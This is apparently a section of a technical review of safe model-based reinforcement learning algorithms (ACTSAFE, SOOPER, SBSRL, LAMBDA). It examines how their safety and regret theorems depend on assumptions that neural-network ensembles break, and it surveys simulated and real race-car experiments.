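In the proof, this introduces a factor of exp(D²/(2σ_a²)), where D is the greatest distance between two commands and σ_a is the spread of the fallback's noise. For two motors with commands from −1 to 1, the factor is about 9 million if σ_a is 0.5, and about 10⁴³ if σ_a is 0.2. The regret bound contains the square of this factor. The bound is therefore useless if the fallback has little noise, but a lot of noise makes the fallback harder to keep safe.

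The same factor appears in the formula for SOOPER's exploration bonus. With σ_a = 0.5, κ = 0.99, β = 7.5, noise of half a centimetre and the other problem constants set to 1, the bonus is about 10²³ points per centimetre of uncertainty. An agent with this bonus would ignore its task until it had almost nothing left to learn, much like ACTSAFE in its early phase.

### How safe does the fallback have to be?

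SOOPER's theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy, without ACTSAFE's restriction to a reachable set. This is possible because of the earlier assumption that, from any state, the fallback's cost is no higher than the best safe policy's.

Suppose the robot is following the best policy and could switch to the fallback after the next step. If it switched, its expected total cost would be the cost so far, plus the cost of that step, plus the fallback's cost from there on. Under the assumption, this is no more than the expected total cost of continuing with the best policy, which is below d on average. With an accurate model, the option of retreating therefore does not cause the rule to block the best policy.

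The condition covers every state, including those that only the best policy would normally visit. A fallback that has learned to take the wide detour may perform poorly when it takes over at full speed between two shelves. A robot that can stop almost anywhere with little loss comes close to meeting the condition. However, a designer can't check the condition exactly without knowing the best policy and the true dynamics.

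The other condition is that the best policy leaves some of the budget unspent. The proof requires this room in the budget, δ_c, to be positive at every step and after every possible history, whereas the budget limits only the average cost. Suppose the best route costs nothing on half of all trips and 8 on the other half. Its average cost of 4 is within a budget of 5, but on a trip that costs 8, SOOPER switches to the fallback before the cost reaches 5, even if its model is perfect. If the fallback earns less from there on, the agent never matches the best policy, and its regret keeps growing in proportion to N.

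The bound therefore extends to the best safe policy overall only if that policy stays within the safety limit by some margin on every trajectory. This condition is hard to meet under Gaussian noise, because a run of unfavorable noise can raise the cost of almost any policy.

### SBSRL stops when it has nothing left to learn

Vignola and colleagues prove that SBSRL stops after at most n̄ episodes, where n̄ is the smallest number for which

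n̄ ≥ C γ³/ε².

Here γ is the information gain from all n̄T readings, and C depends on the number of state components, the episode length, the failure probability and the scale of the rewards, costs and uncertainty. The theorem doesn't include a formula for C, so we can't calculate a number of episodes as we can for ACTSAFE. Halving the accepted shortfall ε multiplies the required number of episodes by at least four.

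The algorithm must eventually stop because it encounters at least a minimum amount of uncertainty in every episode before then, and the information gain limits the total uncertainty it can encounter.

When it does stop, the cost and reward of every certified policy are known to within ε. The certified set also contains every policy connected to an initial policy by a path of policies that are all safe by a margin of ξ, as long as ξ exceeds ε plus the safety margin Δ_ζ.

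A made-up example shows why the margin is enough. Let the budget be 5, with ε = 0.1, Δ_ζ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.25. Every policy on the path has a true cost of at most 4.75, so the sampled models predict a cost of at most 4.85 for any policy on it that is already certified. The test allows predicted costs up to 4.90. If the agent starts from a certified policy and changes it gradually along the path, it can't leave the certified set unless the predicted cost first rises to 4.90, which never happens. The whole path is therefore certified, and the final policy's return is at most ε below that of the best policy on any such path.

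The theorem also requires γ³ to grow more slowly than the number of readings, as ACTSAFE's bound does implicitly. Linear and squared exponential kernels meet this requirement, and so do sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. Gaussian noise can in principle move a robot arbitrarily far, and over an unbounded region the information gain might be infinite. Vignola and colleagues point out that the kernel can first map every state into a bounded range, which limits the gain.

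A finite learning phase also limits cumulative regret. The agent loses at most a fixed amount in each of about γ³/ε² learning episodes, and at most ε in each episode after that. If it knows the total number of episodes N in advance, it can choose ε to keep the total loss to order γN^(2/3). SOOPER's bound of γ^(7/2)√N grows more slowly with N, but it is higher until N exceeds γ¹⁵, or 10¹⁵ episodes for an information gain of 10. This comparison leaves out the constants, and the two theorems measure regret against different policies.

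### Learning without resets

In all four theorems, the agent goes back to the start after every episode. For a real robot, this often means a person has to carry it there. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both leave learning from a single uninterrupted run to future work.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* covers that case. Every plan must lead back to a known safe set under all plausible models, so the agent can start its next plan from there without anyone's help. The paper proves that, in finite time, the agent learns the dynamics well enough for nearly optimal control, and that it satisfies its constraints throughout. The guarantee is again limited to what the agent can explore safely, so the agent may miss a better policy that lies beyond a region it can't safely cross.

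### The four theorems side by side

Only DOPE reaches the best of all safe policies without a condition on how the agent gets there. Its result covers finite problems with randomized policies. In every row of the table, the limit applies to the expected cost of each episode.

| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Probability that all episodes are safe | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOPE | Finitely many states and actions; a baseline with a known cost below the budget | At least 1 − 5δ | Best safe policy | Cumulative regret of order √N |
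| ACTSAFE | Norm bound; Gaussian noise; Lipschitz dynamics and cost; some initial safe policies | At least 1 − δ | Best policy reachable in H expansions | Shortfall of at most ε after about (H + 1)T⁶γ³/ε² episodes, times a constant |
| SOOPER | Norm bound; Gaussian noise; Lipschitz dynamics, reward and cost; a random fallback that costs no more than the best policy from any state; room in the budget after every history | At least 1 − δ | Best safe policy | Cumulative regret of order γ^(7/2)√N |
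| SBSRL | Norm bound; Gaussian noise; Lipschitz prior mean and kernel; an initial policy that is safe by a margin under every initial model | At least 1 − 2δ | Best policy on a connected path of policies that are safe by a margin ξ | Shortfall of at most ε after at most about γ³/ε² episodes, times a constant |

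## What changes when neural networks replace the models of the theory?

The theorems for ACTSAFE, SOOPER and SBSRL apply to agents that learn with Gaussian processes (GPs). The computing time for a GP grows with the cube of the number of readings, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Robots with cameras add another difficulty, because even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Vignola and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with a remote-controlled race car. Its state has seven components, but they had to include past measurements and commands to compensate for delays, which increased the input to 45 numbers.

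For such tasks, researchers use neural networks. They keep the outline of each algorithm but replace most of its parts.

| Algorithm | Models | Stand-in for the highest plausible cost | Planner | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | Five samples of one network's weights | Highest of five predictions | Augmented Lagrangian | Random policy or recorded data |
| ACTSAFE | Ensemble of networks | Predicted cost plus a penalty for disagreement | Log barrier | Warm-up period or simulator |
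| SOOPER | Ensemble of networks | Predicted cost plus a penalty for disagreement | Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a safety check at every step | Cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data |
| SBSRL | Ensemble of five networks | A separate cost limit for each network | Augmented Lagrangian | Recorded data |

### A handful of networks instead of the plausible set

An *ensemble* is a group of networks with the same design but different random starting weights. After training, their predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and may differ elsewhere, so the spread of the predictions can replace σ.

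LAMBDA uses a method called SWAG, which needs only one network. SWAG records the network's weights at regular intervals as training changes them, fits a bell curve to them and draws new sets of weights from the curve. According to *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, LAMBDA uses SWAG because it takes less memory and computing time than an ensemble. To make SWAG cover more of the possible weights, LAMBDA varies the learning rate by a factor of five during training. The width of the curve therefore depends partly on a training setting, whereas the width of a GP band depends on the kernel, the noise level and the inputs.

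A set of five networks contains the true dynamics f* only if one of them reproduces f* exactly at every state and action. This practically never happens, so the model isn't well calibrated in the sense of the theorems, and there is no failure probability δ to use in them.

A weaker condition would be enough for the safety proof, namely that the highest of the five predicted costs is never below the true cost of the policy the agent runs. Suppose each network is equally likely to predict too much or too little for a given policy, independently of the others. The probability that all five predict too little is then 1/32, or about 3%. But the planner compares many policies and tends to choose those with low predicted costs. Among a hundred policies with independent errors, there is a 96% chance that at least one costs more than any of the five networks predicts.

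Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the networks share a design and learn from the same data. For example, all five may underestimate how far the robot slides at speeds it has never tried. If they always err in the same direction, five networks are no safer than one, and the 3% becomes 50%.

The algorithm's optimism about reward has the same weakness. The usual argument for optimism requires the best policy's score to be at least its true reward, but the highest of five predictions may be lower than that.

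The convergence proof for ACTSAFE also relies on σ never increasing as data come in, but the networks' predictions for a state can differ more after retraining than before. A policy that passed the safety test before retraining may then fail it afterward, and the proof no longer limits the length of the early phase.

### Models that change in mid-episode

In the theory, a plausible model is a single function that stays the same throughout a simulated episode. Even with Gaussian processes, both As and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues use a shortcut in their main experiments. They draw each next state at random from the model's current uncertainty, independently of earlier draws, then simulate several episodes this way and take the highest cost among them.

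Independent draws tend to cancel out. Suppose five plausible models differ only in how far the robot drifts sideways at each step, with drifts of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 mm. If the last model is right, the robot ends up 10 cm off course after 50 steps. If the simulation picks one of the five models at random at each step, the simulated robot typically ends up about 1 cm off course. Even the largest deviation among 30 simulated episodes is only about 2 cm, so a shelf 5 cm from the planned route would look safe.

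Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this shortcut. They also tested the method it does cover, which keeps each sampled function fixed, and neither method violated the constraint on their two simulated tasks. In their neural-network version, they simulate each network's predictions separately.

### Costs and states that the agent has to learn

ACTSAFE's theory treats the cost function as known, but in the neural-network version of SBSRL the agent must learn it. LAMBDA trains a classifier to recognise unsafe states and gives unsafe examples extra weight because they become rarer as the agent improves. If the classifier fails to recognise some type of collision, the agent will underestimate the cost even with a perfect dynamics model.

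Camera images raise a more basic problem because they leave no fixed f* for the bands to contain. The networks in LAMBDA and ACTSAFE compress the images into an internal state and predict how that state will change, but that compression is learned and keeps changing during training.

Long plans are also harder to justify, because the agent no longer simulates whole episodes. LAMBDA simulates only 15 steps at a time and estimates the rest with a *critic*, a network that predicts the total reward or cost still to come. Each action lasts two environment steps, so the simulation covers 30 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The bands around the dynamics don't account for the critic's errors.

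### When a penalty for disagreement is an upper bound

SOOPER adds a penalty of λ‖σ_n‖ at every step when it estimates the cost of its fallback. The earlier formula for λ has two parts. One part, multiplied by ‖σ_n‖, is

(1 + √d_x) β‖σ_n‖/σ_w,

which limits the chance that a robot under the worst plausible dynamics and a robot under the best guess land in different places after one step. The other part, C̄κ/(1 − κ), is the most that the rest of the episode can cost if they do. Their product is the most that one uncertain step can add to the expected cost.

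This makes the penalised cost an upper bound if the noise is Gaussian, f* lies within βσ_n of the best guess everywhere, and λ is at least as large as the formula requires. Wendl and colleagues take β from the GP theorem in their proof, but their neural-network version uses the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions as σ_n, and the theorem doesn't provide a β for that.

Such a β may not exist. Suppose five networks predict that the robot will slide 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 cm, but it slides 13 cm. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.14 cm, so β has to be at least 21. If the standard deviation were 0.01 cm, β would have to be at least 300. If all five networks predicted exactly 10 cm, the standard deviation would be zero, so no β would be large enough and the penalty would be zero for any λ.

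ACTSAFE uses the same type of penalty. It notes that a suitable λ makes the estimate pessimistic, but its experiments treat λ as a setting to tune. Tuning λ by hand works well only if the models' disagreement is roughly proportional to their error.

| Route | Predicted cost | Total disagreement | True cost | Correct decision | Values of λ that give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the loading bay | 3 | 0.3 | 6 | Block | Above 6.7 |
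| Along the window | 3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | Allow | At most 2.5 |

No single λ is right for both routes. With λ = 2 the robot may take the unsafe route, and with λ = 7 it may take neither. The designer learns that λ is too low only when a policy exceeds the budget, so the designer must tune λ where violations do no harm. A value that works there may still be too low for a route where the networks' predictions are wrong but closer together.

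In SOOPER, if λ were too low, the check would underestimate the cost of retreating and delay the switch to the fallback. The robot could then continue past the last point where it can retreat within budget.

### Planners that may not find the answer

The theorems assume that the planner finds the best policy among those that satisfy the pessimistic constraint. With neural networks, the planner improves the policy by gradient steps and may stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy but a very different policy would be better.

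LAMBDA and the neural-network version of SBSRL handle the constraint with an *augmented Lagrangian*. The planner subtracts points for exceeding the budget and adjusts the number of points as it learns. After each update, LAMBDA changes the price per unit of cost, called the multiplier, according to the rule

new multiplier = old multiplier + μ(J_c − d), or zero if this is negative,

where μ sets how fast the price changes. There is also a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. With a budget of 5, a predicted cost of 9 and μ = 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.4 at each update until the policy improves.

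The multiplier on cost rises only when the policy is over budget, so the method has to pass through policies that violate the constraint. LAMBDA makes 100 updates between episodes and then runs whatever policy it has reached. In its published settings, the multiplier starts at one millionth and μ at five billionths. An excess of 100 units raises the multiplier by only half a millionth per update, so cost hardly influences the first policies. For other tasks, *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* recommends tuning these settings first, then adjusting the discount factor for cost until the agent satisfies the constraint better.

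ACTSAFE instead uses a *log barrier*, which adds a multiple of ln(d − J_c) to the planner's reward. The logarithm is 1.6 when 5 units of the budget remain, 0 when 1 unit remains and −4.6 when only 0.01 remains, and it falls without limit as the cost approaches the budget. A planner that starts within the budget and takes small enough steps therefore never exceeds it.

This guarantee requires unbiased estimates (right on average) of the reward, the cost and their gradients. As and colleagues say they can't formally satisfy this condition. They still prefer the barrier, because the augmented Lagrangian isn't guaranteed to stay within the constraint during optimisation and led to more unsafe episodes in their comparison. Even a perfect barrier would keep only the *estimated* cost within budget, and that estimate depends on the networks and on λ.

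For their GP experiments, both teams used a random search over sequences of actions and subtracted a fixed penalty for each unit of excess cost. Choosing the size of this penalty takes guesswork that a separate budget was meant to avoid. Vignola and colleagues note that an additional loop to adjust the penalty would enforce the constraint more tightly but take more computing time.

An imperfect planner can also trigger SBSRL's stopping rule too early, because the gradient method may miss a certified policy that still reaches the uncertainty threshold.

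SOOPER is less exposed to planning errors because its safety check runs outside the planner. A badly trained policy reduces the reward but can't override the switch to the fallback. However, the check still relies on a critic, a neural network that has to learn to estimate the cost of falling back.

### Recorded data in place of a known safe policy

The proofs start from a policy that is safe before the first episode. ACTSAFE with camera images instead uses a warm-up period of 200,000 steps, or 4% of the training data. The warm-up data make the networks more accurate, and the agent relies on the networks from then on, but the warm-up doesn't prove that the next policy is safe.

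In an alternative approach, As and colleagues let the agent practise for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment and then moved it to another with different motor gearing and floor damping, which resembles moving from a simulator to a real robot. They describe a trade-off in which a less faithful simulator calls for more pessimism. In the theory, a known limit on the difference between simulator and reality would determine how much pessimism is needed.

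For the race car, Vignola and colleagues used a safe but mediocre policy to record 25,000 transitions, or about seven minutes of driving at 60 transitions per second. In their simulated tasks, the policy that collected the data could be unsafe.

Wendl and colleagues trained one of SOOPER's fallbacks from two million recorded transitions, using an established uncertainty-penalising method and a planner that adjusts the weight given to cost. This fallback's safety therefore depends on the same kinds of approximation as the rest of the algorithm.

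A designer can at least test a starting policy directly, because it is a single, fixed policy. If the robot takes the wide detour 60 times without a collision, the designer can be 95% confident that the chance of a collision is at most 5% per trip. But this test doesn't establish everything the theorems assume, such as the starting policy's safety under every initial model for SBSRL, or SOOPER's condition on the fallback in states that the detour never visits.

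### How far SBSRL is from its own theorem

SBSRL's safety theorem specifies how many sampled models the agent needs and how large a safety margin it must leave. For the earlier example with four state components, B = 2, φ(ζ) = 3 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 1.5 billion sampled models. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in all their GP experiments, to match the amount of computation ACTSAFE uses, and five networks in their main neural-network experiments.

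With 30 samples, the formula guarantees only about a six in a hundred million chance that one of them is close to f*. The true probability may be much higher, since this is a worst-case bound. Simpler systems need fewer samples. For a state with two components, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, the same values give 66,000 samples.

The safety margin, Δ_ζ = ζ √d_x T² C_max/σ_w, can be just as impractical. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, d_x = 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the closest sample is within ζ = 0.001 of the truth. The margin is then 200, although the total cost of an episode can't exceed 100. The budget minus the margin is negative, so even a policy with zero cost fails the test.

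The theorem rules out such a choice by requiring the margin to be smaller than the initial policy's distance from the budget. A margin of 5 would require a ζ of 0.000025, or 1/4,000 of the noise. But a smaller ζ increases φ(ζ), and with four state components, each increase of 1 in φ(ζ) multiplies the required number of samples by about 55. If φ(ζ) rose only from 3 to 4, the agent would need about 80 billion samples.

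In this example, allowing a larger margin ζ doesn't make 30 samples enough for a 95% guarantee either. With B = 2 and four components, the formula gives a minimum of about 8,900 samples, however large ζ is.

In their experiments, Vignola and colleagues found that margins smaller than ACTSAFE needed were enough. They set the uncertainty threshold by hand and kept it fixed because the theoretical value is hard to estimate, so they can't calculate the largest possible shortfall in reward when the agent stops. They describe the neural-network version as an empirical heuristic that the GP theorems don't cover.

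### Why the principles might still carry over

As and colleagues present their theory as a source of design rules: explore where the model is uncertain, estimate costs pessimistically, and run only policies whose estimated costs stay within the limit. These rules make sense for any model that can indicate where it is uncertain. As and colleagues also note that earlier methods with explicit safe sets work only for policies with a few parameters, whereas their camera-based policy has 750,000. For tasks of that size, the only realistic alternatives to a heuristic based on these rules may be other heuristics.

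Vignola and colleagues add that their sample count has to be large enough for the worst function in a very broad class, and that a real car or pendulum is probably much easier to predict. Wendl and colleagues report that the spread of their ensemble reliably measured uncertainty in practice. If so, the penalty is at least larger where the model is more likely to be wrong.

These arguments support the direction of each adjustment better than its size. With the policy and the trained networks held fixed, increasing λ or adding a network can raise the estimated highest cost but never lower it, and increasing the margin makes the test stricter. A designer who wants more caution therefore knows to increase all three. The GP theorems also give the size of the adjustment needed for a chosen δ, but with neural networks the designer has to find it by trial.

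## What have the experiments shown?

For the neural-network versions, experiments are needed to show whether there were enough models and whether the penalties and margins were large enough. Most of the evidence concerns five algorithms: LAMBDA, CERL, ACTSAFE, SOOPER and SBSRL. Yarden As and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich co-wrote all five papers, so the results aren't independent confirmations of one another.

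Most of the tests run in simulators. In Safety-Gym, the most common one, a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching obstacles. The usual budget is again 25 per 1,000-step episode. Another suite, RWRL, adds safety limits to standard control tasks such as swinging up a pole hinged to a moving cart.

### LAMBDA on six navigation tasks

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* tested LAMBDA on six Safety-Gym tasks in 2022. The agent saw only small colour images from the robot's own viewpoint. It trained for one or two million steps, depending on the task, in five runs that differed only in their random seed. The researchers then measured reward and cost over ten separate evaluation episodes.

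The experiments compared LAMBDA with three methods that don't learn a model of the dynamics. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian penalize cost with an adjustable weight, and CPO tries to respect the constraint at every policy update. These methods trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million on the task with a four-legged robot. The table gives LAMBDA's results, with its reward as a multiple of the reward of an agent without a cost limit.

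| Task | Relative reward | Cost per evaluation episode | Cost per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 (reach a goal) | 1.08 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 (the same with more obstacles) | 0.90 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 (reach a goal with a car) | 1.28 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointPush1 (push a box to a goal) | 0.20 | 21.4 | 17 |
| PointButton1 (press a button) | 0.29 | 21.7 | 38 |
| DoggoGoal1 (reach a goal on four legs) | 5.40 | 11.4 | 46 |

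LAMBDA met the budget of 25 on all six tasks at evaluation. PPO-Lagrangian met it on four, TRPO-Lagrangian on three and CPO on none.

LAMBDA also had the highest average relative reward, 1.53 against 0.70 for CPO, but this lead comes entirely from the four-legged robot, where the reference agent earned only about 1 point. On the other five tasks, LAMBDA averaged 0.75. CPO averaged 0.98 but never kept to the budget. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, which usually did, averaged 0.38 and 0.17.

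The last column shows that LAMBDA wasn't safe while it learned. Its average cost during training was above 25 per 1,000 steps on five of the six tasks. Per step, it incurred 47% of the unconstrained agent's cost, compared with about 40% for the two Lagrangian methods and 64% for CPO. LAMBDA still incurred much less cost in total because it learned faster, while its competitors trained for 5 to 50 times as many steps.

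LAMBDA hardly learned anything on PointPush1, where the box the robot was pushing blocked its view of the goal. A version of LAMBDA without the cost limit also failed, and the full version solved the task within budget once the researchers made the box partly transparent. The failure therefore came from the blocked view rather than from pessimism. The three competitors used a simulated distance sensor that sees through objects, so their higher scores on this task don't show that they learn better.

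### Safety during learning: CERL and ACTSAFE

As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, tried to keep such an agent safe while it learns. Their algorithm, CERL, keeps LAMBDA's pessimistic constraint but uses an ensemble of networks and a log barrier. They tested it on three image-based Safety-Gym tasks with extra obstacles, using five seeds and five million steps. Only CERL stayed within budget throughout training, while LAMBDA and CPO took about 1.5 million steps to get within it. LAMBDA ended with a slightly higher reward on one of the tasks. The researchers give the log barrier much of the credit, but CERL also estimates uncertainty differently from LAMBDA, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed.

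As and colleagues first tested ACTSAFE with Gaussian processes (GPs), the setting closest to its theory. The agent explored a pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes each, then used the learned model to plan a swing-up. For the pendulum, the cost was the amount by which its speed exceeded 6, and the budget was zero, so any speed above 6 was a violation.

ACTSAFE incurred no cost while it explored. A version of ACTSAFE that relied on the best-guess model did incur cost, as did OPAX, which explores without regard to safety. But ACTSAFE's caution left it with a lower final reward than either of them.

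The neural-network version of ACTSAFE learned from camera images in Safety-Gym, with ten seeds. After its warm-up period, it violated the constraint much less than LAMBDA, CPO and a variant of SafeDreamer, another model-based method. Its reward was slightly lower than LAMBDA's. Results with the four-legged robot were similar, although As and colleagues left out the box-pushing task because all the competing methods failed at it.

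They also made the reward sparse. In the button-pressing task, for example, the robot earned nothing until it was almost touching the button. An agent that collected data only by pursuing this reward did far worse than ACTSAFE on all three tasks. ACTSAFE exceeded the cost limit once across the three tasks.

On a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, random actions and pure reward-seeking failed. ACTSAFE and an agent with a bonus for uncertainty succeeded, and ACTSAFE earned more reward. One million steps of exploration were enough for ACTSAFE but not for OPAX, which had no safety constraint and succeeded after 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, the constraint kept ACTSAFE's cart in a smaller region, where it came across rewarding states sooner. A safety constraint can therefore speed up learning if the rewards lie inside the safe region.

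When the agent moved from one simulated environment to another with different dynamics, versions without pessimism and the log barrier didn't always stay within budget. Pessimism sometimes reduced the reward. In another experiment by As and colleagues, a simulated humanoid walked through a field of poles. ACTSAFE had far fewer violations than OPAX and earned a competitive reward.

### SOOPER starts from a cautious policy

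Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks: a cart-pole, a two-legged walker, a humanoid, a Safety-Gym navigation task and a race car. They trained each fallback policy in an inaccurate simulator. The cart-pole simulator had the wrong pole length and motor strength, and the race car simulator ignored how the tyres interact with the ground.

SOOPER then had to improve on this policy under the true dynamics without exceeding the budget. The three baselines started from the same policy. SAILR also hands control to a backup policy when an action looks dangerous. The other two, CRPO and a primal-dual method, are standard ways to solve constrained problems but don't guarantee safety during learning.

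Over five seeds, SOOPER stayed within the budget on every task throughout training. On each task, its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every competitor that also stayed safe. It also satisfied the constraint and improved its reward when it learned the cart-pole task from greyscale images, and when it started from a policy trained only on recorded data.

Part of this success comes from starting with a policy for a similar task. Wendl and colleagues showed this by halving the radius of the goal in a navigation task. Agents that started from scratch failed to learn the new task within 200 episodes, even with a safe fallback, while agents that started from a policy for the larger goal succeeded. Those that also used this policy as their fallback learned faster than those whose fallback was to brake.

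In one test, Wendl and colleagues deliberately broke an assumption of the theory. The proofs require Gaussian noise added to the next state, but this test instead added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to the motor commands, which range from −1 to 1. SOOPER still met the budget on all five tasks, with no loss of reward. Safety evidently doesn't always depend on this assumption, at least when the fallback is conservative enough.

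### SBSRL and the best-guess model

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with GPs on the pendulum and cart-pole, with five seeds. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best reward. A version that applied the limit only to the best-guess model exceeded the limit on both tasks.

The experiments also compared three ways of sampling plausible dynamics. Fixed functions and the step-by-step shortcut, both described earlier, led to no violations. Drawing new functions after every episode led to small violations on the cart-pole. The published averages and standard deviations match a case in which only one of five runs exceeded the limit of 1.5, by about 0.13 in its worst episode. Rewards were nearly the same for all three methods on the cart-pole and within about 5% of each other on the pendulum.

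Vignola and colleagues tested the neural-network version of SBSRL on five simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot. For each task, they trained five starting policies from recorded data and continued training each with five seeds, for 25 runs. SBSRL stayed within the safety budget in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER, which was also safe. Several of SOOPER's developers also worked on SBSRL, so they probably knew how to set up SOOPER well for the comparison.

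The experiments also included MBPO, a model-based method with no pessimism about cost, which exceeded the cost limit on only some of the tasks. A task that MBPO can learn safely is a weak test of pessimism, because an agent can stay within the limit there without it.

### Two tests with a real race car

Both teams also trained the remote-controlled race car, which has to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. The cost measures the kinetic energy the car loses in collisions, so a hard crash counts for much more than a light touch.

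Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER from a policy trained in a physics simulator. By the end of training, the car earned about twice the reward of that policy, and its cost stayed within budget throughout all five runs. They repeated the experiment with a fallback policy trained on 25,000 transitions recorded from the real car, and SOOPER again improved on it safely.

Vignola and colleagues trained SBSRL for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It achieved a higher reward than its starting policy and stayed within the cost budget of 15, which allows minor contact with the tyres. The version that used only the average prediction had higher costs.

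These are the most realistic tests of the five algorithms, because neither team could choose the car's true dynamics. Both had to cope with delays in the motors and the tracking system. The conditions were otherwise favourable, because a motion-capture system tracked the car's position, the car had a single short task, and it returned to the start after every episode.

### Pessimism, optimism and expansion

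The clearest support for pessimism comes from *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one part of an algorithm to see what that part contributes. Agents that relied on the best-guess model broke the limit with ACTSAFE's GPs and with both SBSRL's GPs and its neural networks, and had higher costs on the real car.

Changing the amount of pessimism also had the expected effect, with more pessimism improving safety but lowering reward. On the cart-pole, Wendl and colleagues found that a larger penalty for uncertainty made SOOPER satisfy the constraint more reliably, while a smaller one gave a higher reward. Vignola and colleagues varied the number of networks on the same task and found that five were enough for safety. Adding more kept the agent further below the limit but slightly lowered its reward.

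Wendl and colleagues also combined SOOPER's safety check with a different training method, CRPO. The agent was still safe on all their tasks, as the theory predicts, but it learned more slowly and collected less reward.

The evidence for optimism is weaker. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* compared LAMBDA with a greedy version that averaged the predictions of five sampled models instead of taking the highest. The greedy version generally earned less and was less safe, and it failed to learn the button task. But averaging removes both optimism about reward and pessimism about cost, so either change could have lowered the reward. SBSRL isn't optimistic about reward, yet it came close to the best reward on the pendulum and cart-pole. Optimism therefore seems unnecessary on those two tasks, although it may matter on harder ones.

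Expansion determines whether a calibrated agent can reach the best safe policy, but the experiments only partly isolate it. ACTSAFE did much better than a reward-seeking agent when rewards were sparse, but an agent that pursues only reward has little to guide it in such tasks even without a cost limit. The result shows that seeking out uncertainty helps an agent find rewards, but not that it helps the agent certify new policies as safe.

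In cart-pole tests of SOOPER's exploration bonus, average regret was lowest with a medium-sized bonus. Wendl and colleagues explain that a small bonus left the agent unable to enlarge its safe region, while a large one made it explore for too long. But they varied the exploration and expansion bonuses together, so the effect of expansion alone is unknown.

SBSRL's uncertainty threshold also worked best at a medium value on the pendulum. If the threshold was too high, no certified policy could reach it, so the agent soon dropped the threshold and behaved almost as it would have without one. Learning took longer if the threshold was too low. With a suitable value, SBSRL learned faster than versions of ACTSAFE that only explored for their first three or five episodes.

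A cleaner test of expansion would resemble the earlier polished-floor example, where the reward is easy to find and the only obstacle to taking the best route is that it hasn't been certified safe. Researchers could run the same agent with and without expansion. The theory predicts that both versions would stay safe, but only the one with expansion would switch to the best route.

### Comparisons in other papers

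Other researchers have tested some of these methods or similar ones. *PIGDreamer* (2025) compares its method with LAMBDA, using LAMBDA's original settings except that each action lasts four environment steps instead of two. The robot can therefore react only half as often, and LAMBDA's simulated plans cover 60 steps instead of 30, so the comparison does not exactly replicate the 2022 experiments.

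*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compared several safe learning methods on Safety-Gym-style tasks, using sensor readings instead of images as input. SafeDreamer had very few safety violations but earned much less reward than other methods. On two hard tasks with legged robots, SafeDreamer stopped improving, while methods without a learned model succeeded.

This differs from what As and colleagues found with images, where a variant of SafeDreamer generally did worse than ACTSAFE on both safety and reward. The two studies used different variants, inputs and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a method's safety ranking in one set-up may not hold in another.

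*CAPSULE* (2026) provides some support for the general approach. Its method, which also uses an ensemble to estimate uncertainty, had fewer violations than its competitors on several simulated control tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it had the fewest violations, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than it did but had the most violations. These results don't measure how well LAMBDA or its successors work, but they make it less likely that the benefit of modelling uncertainty is limited to one group's software.

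### How much does a safe result prove?

Because the constraint limits expected cost, researchers check it by averaging the cost over several episodes. With few episodes, a policy that is over budget may appear safe by luck. Suppose a policy's true average cost is 30, the budget is 25, and the standard deviation of cost across episodes is 30 (an invented figure). The table shows how often this policy would pass a single check, using a normal approximation.

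| Episodes per check | Used for | Chance that the unsafe policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LAMBDA and CERL | 30% |
| 50 | ACTSAFE in Safety-Gym | 12% |
| 128 | SOOPER in simulation | 3% |

A policy that passes many checks in a row is much less likely to have been lucky than one that passes a single check. Wendl and colleagues reported the highest average cost measured at any point in training. This is a demanding standard because even a policy slightly under budget would occasionally fail a check by chance.

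The number of runs also limits what the experiments can show. The theorems guarantee that learning stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ, and each complete training run is one test of that guarantee. If 45% of runs were unsafe, five safe runs in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so five safe runs only rule out failure rates above 45% at 95% confidence. Three safe runs, as on the race car with SBSRL, rule out rates above 63%, and 25 rule out rates above 11%. Ruling out rates above 5%, to support δ = 0.05, would take 59 safe runs.

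Combining the runs from all five of SBSRL's simulated tasks would give 125 runs and a limit of about 2.4%. But the runs on each task aren't independent, because they all began with the same recorded data. If that data misrepresented part of the task, all 25 runs could go wrong together. The five tasks also aren't a random sample of the tasks people might give a robot.

### How close did the agents get to the best safe policy?

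It is hard to tell whether the agents found the best safe policy, because nobody knows its exact reward on tasks like these. The LAMBDA experiments divided each reward by that of an unconstrained agent trained with PPO. If the PPO agent had found the best policy, no safe agent could have scored above 1, yet LAMBDA scored 1.28 with the car and 5.40 with the four-legged robot. The PPO agent was evidently far from optimal on those tasks, and may have been on others.

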